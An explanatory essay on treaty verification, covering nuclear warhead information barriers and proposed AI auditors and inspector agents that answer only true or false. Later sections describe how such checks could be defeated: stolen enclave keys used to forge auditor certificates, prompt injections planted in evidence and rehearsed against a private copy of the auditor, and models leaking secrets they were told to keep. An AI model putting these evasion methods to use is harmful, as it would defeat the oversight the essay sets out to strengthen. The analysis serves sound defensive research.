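Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes it. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays, and TRIS uses a sodium iodide crystal to record how many arrive at each energy. This detailed record, or spectrum, could reveal a good deal about a warhead, so TRIS condenses it into 17 counts, each covering a broad band of energies, and keeps them inside the machine.

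To make a template, TRIS measures the reference warhead, subtracts the background radiation, stores the 17 results with their margins of error, and digitally signs the file. The signing key depends on random numbers from both the inspector and the host, who owns the warhead, so neither can forge a template alone. The key disappears when the power goes off.

To check another warhead, TRIS verifies the template's signature and measures the new object. For each band, it squares the difference between the template's count and the new object's count, then divides by the variance expected from chance and from small differences between warheads of the same type. The average of these values should be about 1 for a matching object. TRIS confirms the object if the average is below 4.

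The processor consists of two computers in a welded steel case. The "red" one handles the secret data, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. A steel plate about a centimeter thick separates them, and signals cross it as light through pinholes. During a measurement, the red computer can send only numbered codes, and the black computer displays the fixed message for each code.

Sandia ranked protecting the secrets above convincing the inspector, so the host supplies the equipment and the inspector needs a way to check it. A scanner reads the random crystal patterns in the welds, which identify the case and would show whether anyone had opened it. To check the programs, the inspector types in a number, and each computer combines it with its own program to calculate a hash. The hash must match the one from an identical processor whose programs the inspector knows to be correct.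 The host can't calculate the hash in advance without knowing the number.

But the machine under suspicion calculates its own hash, so a hidden chip could, in principle, supply the expected hash while the rest of the machine ran a different program. Sandia's *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* also reports more ordinary gaps in the original design. The unit that sorted the detector's signals by energy sat outside the protected case, and one internal chip held data that the software check didn't cover.

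### CIVET and the search for hidden parts

In the early 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to build a computer simple enough to inspect. Its system, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), was built around a single custom circuit board with an Intel 80186-type processor and no operating system. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) explains the design.

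All of CIVET's memory is on four removable cards. The first holds the program both sides have agreed on, the second holds the template and is controlled by the host, the third holds check codes supplied by the inspector, and the fourth is working memory, which goes blank when the power is off. Before the processor runs any instruction, a circuit compares it with the inspector's codes and stops the machine if they don't match. A germanium detector measures the object's gamma rays, the program analyzes them, and the display shows only whether the object passed. American agencies used CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999).

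A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics then studied the design with Brookhaven. They approved of the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the lack of an operating system. They also listed many ways someone might cheat with a system of this kind. For example, a memory chip could be disguised as a capacitor. Someone could shine radiation through a wall to falsify the measurement, or put a radioactive label on a fake warhead to trigger a false pass. The team wanted both sides' representatives to go through a metal detector and have their glasses, rings and hearing aids checked. Despite CIVET's openness, the team couldn't get a description of some of the commercial software that Brookhaven had used to prepare the program.

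### Why neither side can accept the other's electronics

The host must be sure that an information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its result is genuine. Specialists call the second requirement authentication. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) reported in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. The United States once approved one for use on a secret object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not check the device. In 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* still described authentication as an open problem.

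A host that builds the device could make fakes pass, and an inspector that builds it could secretly record the measurements. Building it together helps, but someone still has to manufacture the chips. Kowitt and colleagues note that a modern chip contains millions of parts about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, cites a subtler attack, in which researchers altered only the traces of impurities that control how a transistor behaves. This left the chip's layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

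Testing the finished device doesn't solve the problem, because the device could pass every test and fail only when it received a secret signal. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Oxford's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* similarly finds that no single safeguard against chip tampering is sufficient, and recommends using several, with the strictest checks on the most important chips.

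Random selection is a partial remedy. The inspecting side might supply ten copies of a device, and the host would take apart eight chosen at random and leave two for the inspection. If the inspectors had altered two copies, the chance that both would be left for the inspection is 1 in 45. Kowitt and colleagues use a formula of this kind. However, a single altered copy would be left one time in five, and one could be enough to leak a secret. The method also works only if taking a device apart reveals the alteration, which is hard to do with modern chips.

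Some researchers have therefore turned to older or simpler hardware. Glaser and colleagues use a 1970s-era 6502 processor and store the template on a punched card. The parties publish a hash of the card so that the host can't later replace it. A plutonium ball matched its own template in all 100 measurements.

Kowitt and colleagues built a device without processors or software. It contains about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough to X-ray or take apart one by one. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that get through during two agreed time windows, one of which corresponds to an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. An extra uranium foil, whose thickness the inspectors don't know, disguises the result. In tests, the device clearly distinguished highly enriched uranium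 from depleted uranium.

This is probably as close as anyone has come to electronics that a rival could check. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested the device on plutonium, or on fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave open how to check the detector and cables, and how to prove where the parts came from. The device is easier to trust partly because it can do so little, and changing what it measures means physically adjusting or replacing its components.

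### What the Chinese researchers simulated

In May 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese scientists had developed an AI system that could distinguish real warheads from decoys. The Star reprinted the article as *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). Sify, an Indian website, attributed the system to Tsinghua University and China's leading weapons laboratories. The researchers' paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), lists only the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. It describes a computer simulation, and the researchers did not build the system or use it to measure a real warhead.

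They wanted to do without a template. They argue that an inspector can't be certain the template warhead is real, and that the template might leak secrets. A template also works for only one design. Their scheme draws on *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, a 2014 paper from a group that included Glaser and Barak. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the 2014 design, the host secretly loads an array of detectors with the reverse of a real warhead's image. If the inspected object matches, measuring it fills in the reverse image and every detector ends up with about the same count, so the secret image never appears.

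The Chinese scheme replaces the reverse image with a scrambled one. In the simulation, a source fires fairly slow neutrons at the object. They split atoms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, but few atoms of uranium-238. The splitting atoms release faster neutrons, which pass through a polyethylene plate with 400 holes. The host fills 60% of the holes with polyethylene rods, in a random pattern that the inspector doesn't know. The plate stands in front of 1,024 bubble detectors, small tubes of liquid in which fast neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics that could hide a recorder.

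A neural network decides from the bubble counts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. Lyu and colleagues trained it on simulated measurements labeled "real" or "fake". One of the "real" warheads was a simplified model that other researchers had published in 1990, with 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 96%. To make the fakes, the team reduced the enrichment to 49%, removed 4 kilograms of the uranium or replaced uranium with lead. They also used other warhead designs, whose details they keep secret.

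The paper reports that the network recognized the real and fake objects, but it gives no error rate or number of examples used. The press article's claims of "extremely high accuracy" and "millions" of simulated components don't appear in the paper. The paper illustrates two kinds of fake, but both differ greatly from the real warhead, so they don't show whether the network would detect half a kilogram of missing uranium. All the published examples use uranium, although many warheads contain plutonium.

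The network also classifies loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if their mass and enrichment match. Lyu and colleagues did this deliberately, to show that the network doesn't depend on the warhead's design. But a state could then hand over 12 kilograms of loose uranium and keep an assembled weapon. The state would still have to give up enough uranium for a bomb, so the scheme might be more useful for a treaty that limits uranium than for one that limits warheads.

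### Whether a rival could trust the network

Under the proposal, the host declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors turn the declaration into computer models under the host's supervision. Both sides then run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program. Joint training should make it harder for either side to add a backdoor, but it doesn't ensure that the training data is accurate. If the host declares a false design, the network may learn to accept a fake. A detailed declaration of the real design would reveal it to the inspectors before the inspection begins.

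A network trained on secret designs might also retain information about them. Hamel (2019) warns in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that a template is sensitive information. The Chinese network replaces the template with numerical weights, but those weights come from the training data. An inspector with a copy could feed it data for thousands of imaginary warheads and study which ones it accepted. Sealing the program would limit this, but it would also make it harder for the inspector to test thoroughly for mistakes.

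The two sides could avoid most of this by training only on published or invented designs. The network would then contain no secrets, and each side could keep a copy. Because the inspectors see the scrambled bubble counts, each side could also enter them into its own computer and compare the answers, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. This would be an advantage over TRIS, which needs a trusted computer because the measurements inside it are secret. However, a network trained on invented designs might still misjudge a real warhead.

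The sides could test the network on objects that aren't secret, such as blocks of enriched uranium, depleted uranium and lead. They would need to use real detectors, since a network that performs well in a simulation can fail on equipment that behaves slightly differently. A host with its own copy would probably also search for a fake warhead that the network accepts.

The polyethylene plate would need as much testing as the network, because it provides most of the protection for the warhead's secrets. The simulated readings plainly show that the warhead is round when there is no plate, but the image no longer matches the warhead's shape once the plate is added. Lyu and colleagues don't calculate how much an inspector could still infer. The total count falls when there is less uranium-235, so an inspector could probably use it to estimate the amount. Averaging the results from many random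 patterns might also reveal some of the shape.

Repeating the measurement may be less convincing than the paper suggests. The paper compares the inspection to testing a person who claims to know the password to a door inside a ring-shaped tunnel. The person enters by either side, and the verifier then calls out which side to leave by. Someone without the password would succeed half the time by luck, but would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. A fake warhead doesn't rely on luck in this way, because if the network has a blind spot for a certain kind of fake, it may accept that fake under every pattern of rods.

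According to the press article, the researchers also had to persuade Chinese military leaders that the system wouldn't leak secrets, and persuade other countries to adopt it. They had done neither by May 2025.

### What changes in a data center

The problem with electronics also applies to AI agreements and is probably worse there. TRIS and CIVET compared a few numbers, whereas an inspector agent would have to run a large language model on advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, from Nvidia to the memory makers, had tampered with those chips. Open-source processors are easier to examine but far slower. Scher and Thiergart don't know what would satisfy both sides, and think it could take years of joint work.

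Drawing on warhead research, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design for the devices that would collect data from AI chips, keep it as simple as possible, and examine it together. They acknowledge that this would be harder for the chips that analyze the data. A power sensor could perhaps be as simple as the 500-part device, but a language model needs much more complex hardware.

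Templates are much less useful in a data center. A warhead of a given type gives off nearly the same radiation each time someone measures it, so 17 numbers can be enough to recognize it. But the work in a data center changes from hour to hour, and there is no reference copy of "permitted computing" to compare it with. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. That is slightly too strong, since power use can reveal training while it is happening, though not whether the training method is banned.

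Kimpson's detector, which uses recordings of declared work, is the nearest equivalent to a template, but it raises a false alarm on any harmless new job. Warhead inspectors don't have this problem because a real warhead's radiation shouldn't change from one day to the next.

Unlike a warhead, software can be copied and run again. When a verifier re-runs part of a declared job, the job in effect provides its own template. The verifier still needs somewhere to do this without exposing the company's secrets, but the two sides don't need a single machine that they both trust. Cankaya's later *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that each side repeat the work on hardware that it alone trusts, and that they then compare results.

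The wider history of nuclear inspections is more encouraging than the history of warhead measurement. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at treaties that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit arsenals or ban tests, and found no known major failures in the strongest verification system used for each kind. Earlier, weaker systems failed, most notably in Iraq, and governments strengthened them. States also allowed inspectors close to very sensitive sites. Baker concludes that verifying large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, if researchers develop secure ways to check the chips without exposing private data.

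That condition is demanding. The successful nuclear systems mostly tracked missiles, nuclear material and explosions, and none had to confirm what was inside a warhead. States could take a similar approach to AI by counting chips and data centers. If they also wanted to regulate what the chips compute, they would need to solve a problem much closer to confirming a warhead's contents, which researchers haven't solved.

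## An AI auditor that sees secrets and answers only true or false

A warhead inspector asks the same question every time, so a fixed comparison of measurements can answer it. Questions about AI development are harder to automate because the evidence is code, logs and notes that each company writes in its own way. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues, of Google and Google DeepMind, proposed that a language model could read such material and release only an answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind, built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

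### A model in place of a mutual friend

Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much money they have. They could each tell a mutual friend, who would announce the answer, but then the friend would know both figures. Shumailov and colleagues suggest replacing the friend with a language model. The millionaires would agree on the model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt telling it to reply "first" if the first figure is bigger and "second" otherwise. The system would accept only whole numbers of a fixed length and release only one of those two words.

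In their more realistic example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords without encrypting them, but the company doesn't want to show anyone its code. Both sides agree on a model and a prompt, which tells the model to answer YES only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the code and the database but can't change anything, and it can reply only YES or NO. If the reply is YES, both sides find out.

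Shumailov and colleagues call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment and set three conditions for it. The model must keep no memory of what it reads. Information must move only along routes both sides have agreed on, and each side must be able to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in place. The model must be good at the task and trustworthy, which includes having no backdoors. In early 2025 they considered all three only partly achievable.

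An extreme version of the proposal would build the model into its own chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory. The X-ray is the weak step because the parts of a modern chip are too small for it to show.

### What cryptography can and can't replace

Cryptographers solved the millionaires' problem in 1982 without a trusted third party. Their method, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without revealing them to one another. Suppose two companies want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros, and the calculation becomes a small circuit that counts the positions where both rows have a one. One company encrypts every part of the circuit,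 and the other runs the encrypted version without learning what the values mean.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, also requires the claim to be written as a circuit. Nobody knows how to write a circuit that checks, for example, whether a program contains a new training method.

| Method | Suitable questions | What drives the cost | What the parties have to trust |
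|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Exact calculations on several parties' secrets | Size of the circuit | Mathematics, and sometimes that the parties don't collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Exact claims about one party's secret | Size of the circuit | Mathematics |
| Trusted capable model environment | Loosely defined questions about messy data | Amount of text and size of the model | The model, and the machine that runs it |

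A prover could try to combine the methods by having a language model read the records and then giving a zero-knowledge proof that the model ran correctly. Researchers have produced such proofs for language models, but *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that in practice these proofs suit small tools better than models with billions of weights.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a more basic limit on checks that depend on outside judgment or measurement. Suppose a drug company claims that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A buyer who doubts the results would have to order the tests again, which means submitting the molecule. If the buyer never does, the company could invent the results and send the buyer exactly the same messages. No protocol can avoid this dilemma for every such claim, even if the buyer can spend far longer on the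 check than the tests took. A protocol may still avoid it for some claims.

The dilemma disappears if the laboratory signs its results, because the company can then prove that it holds signed results supporting its claim without showing the buyer the molecule. But both sides have to trust whoever signs. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that when the judgment comes from an AI model, trusted hardware could run the model and sign its answers, which is roughly what Rowstron's design does.

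Shumailov and colleagues admit that their guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, partly because human language is too imprecise to define exactly what the model should calculate. They also tested a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a problem with an exact answer, which was to check whether a network of points had been colored so that no two connected points shared a color. Over a thousand random networks, its accuracy was only 35%. Current models are much better, but the test still suggests leaving exact steps to ordinary software, because the model more often succeeded in writing a correct program for the check.

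In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea "still mostly science fiction". He did see one advantage over a human go-between, which is that both sides can test the model in their own laboratories as often as they like.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron's system has three AI agents. The prover's agent holds the secret files, the verifier's agent decides what to ask, and the auditor reads the files and answers. The auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor's program is public, so both sides can study it beforehand.

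Before the audit, the prover calculates a hash of every file and then a single hash of the whole list. That hash and the session's rules form the first link in a chain. Each time the auditor requests something and the prover replies, both calculate a new hash from the previous hash, the request and the reply. Changing one letter of an early reply would change every later hash. Both agents sign the chain as they go, so neither can later deny what the auditor read.

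The auditor can list files, read them or search them. If a file doesn't match its hash from the start of the audit, the audit stops, so the prover can't swap files in response to the questions.

The verifier's agent usually starts with a broad question, such as whether a program does what a document describes, and breaks it into many small ones. The auditor may answer each of these only with true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other output, including any secret the verifier might trick the auditor into writing out. The verifier receives a signed certificate for each answer. The auditor's full reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the prover can open.

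The system can run in two modes. In local mode, a small open-weight model, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, runs entirely inside the TEE, and no file leaves it. In remote mode, the auditor sends what it reads to a more capable commercial model, such as GPT or Gemini. The verifier still sees only the four answers, but the company running the model sees parts of the prover's files.

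Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects it to be temporary. A business that already has a confidentiality agreement with Google might accept it, but a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to send its training code to an American AI company. Remote mode also gives the verifier weaker evidence, because the TEE can certify the auditor's program but not a model running in someone else's data center.

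### What a sealed processor proves, and to whom

A TEE encrypts its part of a computer's memory with keys that the computer's owner and operating system don't have. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the signed message also contains a number supplied by the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. This process, called remote attestation, lets the verifier confirm that the program on a distant machine is the auditor that both sides approved.

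Large language models also need GPUs. Shumailov and colleagues noted that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no mechanism to keep data in the GPU's own memory confidential. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell chips protect model weights and prompts in GPU memory and on the links between chips. This makes it more realistic to run a large open-weight model in local mode.

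Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly for cloud computing, where a customer wants to hide data from the company that owns the machine. They mostly assumed that this company wouldn't take the hardware apart. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a way to certify facts about AI models using TEEs, also excludes them. A state that hosts the auditor in its own data center could spend months on such an attack.

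In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as cheap and simple and says it takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. A state that owns the machine would already have that control. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and that the same keys can be used to defeat Nvidia's protections. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using only software.

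A prover with a stolen key could sign fake answers in the auditor's name without ever running the auditor. The verifier would then receive a valid certificate for a finding of no violation.

The prover must also trust the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and anyone who can sign as the manufacturer can vouch for a machine that isn't sealed. Beijing would have to consider whether Washington could force a company to do this and then read everything the auditor read. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese processor. Putting the machine in a building that both sides guard would make physical attacks harder, but it wouldn't show that the manufacturer is honest. Some proposals avoid relying on shared hardware.

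### The trial on 21 research projects

Rowstron tested the system on a task from academic publishing, where reviewers check whether a paper's code does what the paper describes. The trial used 21 published computer science papers with public code, which the system treated as secret. The verifier had to establish five things about each project:

- whether the code implements the paper
- whether there is good evidence that it produced the paper's results
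- whether it is complete and tested
- whether it is of production or prototype quality
- whether its cryptography is correct.

The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview in remote mode. The test computer had no TEE, so Rowstron simulated one. The results are therefore evidence about the model's judgment but not about the security of the sealed machine. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

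For the first two properties, 37 of the 42 answers were yes, as expected for published work. Rowstron checked the other five and thought they were correct. One project's code lacked the modified version of Linux that its paper described, and another seemed to be little more than an empty shell. In a third case, the experiment scripts were missing, but the paper had said they were in a different version of the code. The auditor was right about the files it received, although the researchers may have done nothing wrong.

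As a negative control, Rowstron repeated the audits but gave the verifier the wrong paper for each project. All 42 answers to the first two questions were no. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because two unrelated projects differ in almost every respect. A state that wanted to cheat would submit code that matched its declaration nearly everywhere.

One example was more demanding. Rowstron ran the system on a draft of the paper about it, and the system correctly reported that the code didn't yet include the question limit described in the draft.

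The wrong paper changed 18 of the 63 answers (29%) about the other three properties, which depend only on the code and so should not have been affected. (Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which is correct only if the total also includes the first two properties.) The answers about cryptography were the least stable, with 8 of 21 changing, although that question sounds the most objective of the three. Some of the projects apparently contained no cryptography for the auditor to judge.

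Rowstron also gave another AI tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the files and the first set of verdicts. It agreed with every answer on the first two properties and disputed 11 of the remaining 63, though in three of those it gave the same answer and disputed only the reasons. Both systems used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Rowstron didn't check every statement by hand.

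*RECLAIM* (2026) made a larger comparison with human judgment while testing whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. An AI auditor read the evidence from each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. Three people graded the same 396 attempts without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's agreement with them, measured as an F1 score, was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's verdicts of success that the graders agreed with and the share of the graders' verdicts of success that the auditor also reached. If both were 82%, nearly one in five of the auditor's verdicts of success would be wrong by the graders' standard. That error rate might be acceptable for sorting conference papers, but it is far too high for deciding whether a rival state has broken a treaty.

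### Eighty bits at a time

Limiting the auditor to four answers also limits how much a dishonest verifier can learn. One answer out of four carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits of information. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, which gives

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits per session.

Rowstron concludes that a verifier couldn't reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit encryption key. This is clearly right for weights. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 6.5 trillion bits in total, so copying it at 80 bits per session would take about 81 billion sessions. A key is also safe in a single session, because 176 of its bits would still be unknown.

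Several sessions together could leak the whole key. At up to 80 bits per session, four sessions could carry 320 bits, more than the key's 256. Three might be enough, since 240 bits would leave only 16 unknown, and a computer could quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. This is the worst case, in which the key is among the files and the verifier words its questions so that each of the four possible answers gives away two more bits. But an inspection system that runs for years can't rule it out by limiting each session separately, because one session a week would allow up to 4,160 bits a year.

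A treaty would therefore need a total budget that lasts as long as the secrets do and covers every state entitled to ask questions, since allies could pool their answers. Forty questions may also be too few for a thorough audit. In the trial, seven of the 21 audits used more than 40, and the longest used 54, which could carry 108 bits.

The number of bits leaked is a poor measure of the damage. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item in a million, and a single question can reveal whether a company uses a particular training method. Rowstron mentions a simple extension that would let the prover approve each question before the auditor answers it.

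Agreed questions also let an honest prover reveal very little. Suppose the two sides settle on 40 questions about compliance, each with a 99% chance of the innocent answer and a 1% chance of one alternative. Each answer then carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, and all 40 together carry about 3 bits, because the verifier already expected the innocent answers.

The 80-bit bound also doesn't include what a verifier could learn from how long each answer takes. In the test on Rowstron's own code, the auditor took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer simple questions. If a verifier could make the auditor take longer for some secrets than for others, and could distinguish 16 different delays, each answer could leak another 4 bits, and a session of 40 questions could leak 240 bits instead of 80. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but hasn't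 implemented this. At 20 minutes per answer, the session would take more than 13 hours.

### Why the auditor can't explain itself

Governments would probably want reasons as well as an answer, but a model that has seen secrets may leak them if it writes freely. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to hint at the word, and asked it for a short story. Another model then read two stories and tried to tell which one came from the model with that word. For the model that leaked most, the reader was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

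The secret word never appeared in a story, but the models revealed it through their choice of subject. One with the word "violin", for example, described a slender stringed instrument. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, most of them overcorrected. One model with the word "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. This made the secret harder to name, but the avoidance was still a clue. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones from the same family.

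Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. This supports Rowstron's choice of four fixed answers, which leave the model even less freedom. An audit report would allow more freedom than a joke, but it might leak less than a story because its subject is fixed. In the same experiments, most models leaked little through five-paragraph essays. But the auditor would know far more than one word, and it would have to write about the information it was supposed to protect.

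Rowstron's verifier writes a paragraph about each property. This is fairly safe for the prover because the verifier has seen only the four kinds of answer. But the paragraph can contain mistakes that the verifier can't detect. According to Gemini CLI, one paragraph named the wrong main programming language for a project and missed its test suite. A government that used these paragraphs as evidence would have trouble telling which statements came from the auditor's answers and which the verifier's model had added.

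### "Was this model trained above the threshold?"

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty would allow. Training it on 25 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit.

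Inspectors could divide the question into parts that an auditor can answer from the developer's code and logs:

- Does the code define a model with at most 8 billion weights?
- Do the logs show at most 15 trillion tokens, including restarts?
- Did training start from random weights, and not from a model that already existed?
- Do the final weights in the records match those of the model now in use?

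Ordinary software could do most of the counting and compare the weights by their hashes. The language model would be more useful for the parts that need interpretation, such as recognizing that a script labeled "evaluation" also changes the weights. The list of questions should be fixed in advance, because a verifier that could choose its own limits could ask whether the total was below 5 × 10²³, then below 6 × 10²³, and soon learn the size of the run quite precisely.

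The treaty would also have to say what counts as training. A developer might generate training text with an older model or discard several failed runs before the final one. If the treaty doesn't say whether to count that computing, two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree. The parties would also need to decide how to treat an answer of "unsure". Treating it as a violation would penalize honest developers with untidy records, but otherwise cheaters would have a reason to keep their records untidy.

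Such an auditor would complement a proof of computation. A chip's certificate can include the hash of the program that produced a model, which identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a language model in a TEE could read the private code and produce a report on its properties that includes the code's hash. The report would then apply whenever a chip certifies that it is running code with that hash. Inspectors would need one audit for each version of a program instead of one for each run, so they would also use fewer questions.

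Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for finished models. One country would write a classifier that the other must run on everything its models read and write, and the classifier would report only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could examine the flagged items on a computer with no outside connections. Scher and Thiergart think the classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious forbidden project would need many queries. If it caught only 5% of violations, it would almost certainly catch at least one in 1,000, provided the misses were independent. They might not be, since a state that found one way past the classifier would use it every time. Scher and Thiergart would therefore hide the classifier's workings from the state that runs it. That seems hard to combine with Rowstron's approach, which publishes the auditor's program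 so that both sides can trust it.

### Files that nobody handed over

The hash chain shows which files the auditor read and that nobody altered them during the audit, but not that the prover handed over everything. A developer with two training runs could submit complete and accurate records of the smaller one, and the auditor would truthfully answer that they show no violation.

Counting chip-hours would partly close this gap, because inspectors could ask the auditor whether the records account for at least 99% of a site's total. A cheating developer would then have to invent work to explain the missing hours, or use hidden chips.

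Checking a log's hash doesn't show whether the log was forged, because a forged log has as valid a hash as a real one. Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, in which a party encrypts and declares its full account at the start and reveals parts of it later. If a developer had to commit to its logs every day, it couldn't invent a clean history just before an inspection. It could still write false entries each day, so inspectors would also need to re-run some of the declared work. Rowstron's auditor only reads files, though Rowstron says it could be extended to run the code as well.

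### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An auditor has to read whatever the prover gives it, including any prompt injections. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. CyberScoop quotes the agency's warning that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on other people, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would miss many of them.

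*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan AI, reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. Newer models have since replaced these. But even if only 0.5% of attempts succeed, or one in 200, a state with its own copy of the auditor could rehearse thousands in private and submit only one that worked. Shumailov and colleagues see the same drawback in open models, although a TEE can fully attest only to a model whose weights and code the parties can share.

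Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading planted text and relies on deterrence. A prover who plants text has to do so before the audit begins, and the text becomes part of a record the prover has signed. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain any sign of manipulation, though the answer may be unreliable if the planted text has already manipulated the auditor.

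Deterrence of this kind works best when someone can force the prover to open the record. A court could order a company to do so, but there may be no court that can compel a state. In Rowstron's design, the prover keeps the full transcript, and only the prover can decrypt the auditor's report. A government that had cheated successfully would therefore hold the proof of its own cheating and could refuse to release it. A treaty could require the prover to deposit an encrypted copy with a panel that both sides appoint, but the panel's members could then read the secrets that the auditor was meant to keep from people.

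## Inspector agents inside a rival's data center

Rowstron's auditor relies on a sealed processor that a rival government may not trust, and it reads only the files the prover hands over. In June 2026, MIRI published a working paper in which Cankaya tries to avoid both problems. Devices inside the data center would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves its AI chips. The verifier would later choose some fingerprints, and both sides' computers would re-run the work behind them in a guarded facility. An inspector agent could then judge whether the treaty allowed that work.

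The paper is a draft with long lists of open questions, and Cankaya published it partly so that other specialists would point out its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system, although some of the parts exist.

### Rules that a FLOP count can't check

Cankaya imagines that the United States and China agree on rules for using models as well as for training them. Developers would run only models on an approved list, even inside their own companies. They would keep the models' written reasoning readable and not let anyone use a model for purposes on a forbidden list, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Inspectors would learn little about whether a data center kept these rules from how many FLOP it performed or how much of its work was training. The evidence therefore has to be detailed enough to identify every forward pass.

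Using an approved model for a forbidden purpose is the hardest violation to detect, because the model, chips and power use would all look normal. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this could also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run, since either would produce traffic that doesn't match the declared work.

The paper assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all of its companies to break the rules, and the verifier is another government working with all of its companies that wants to steal the prover's weights and code.

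### Recording a request without reading it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request travels along an optical fiber to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips whose only link to the outside is monitored. The reply leaves by the same fiber.

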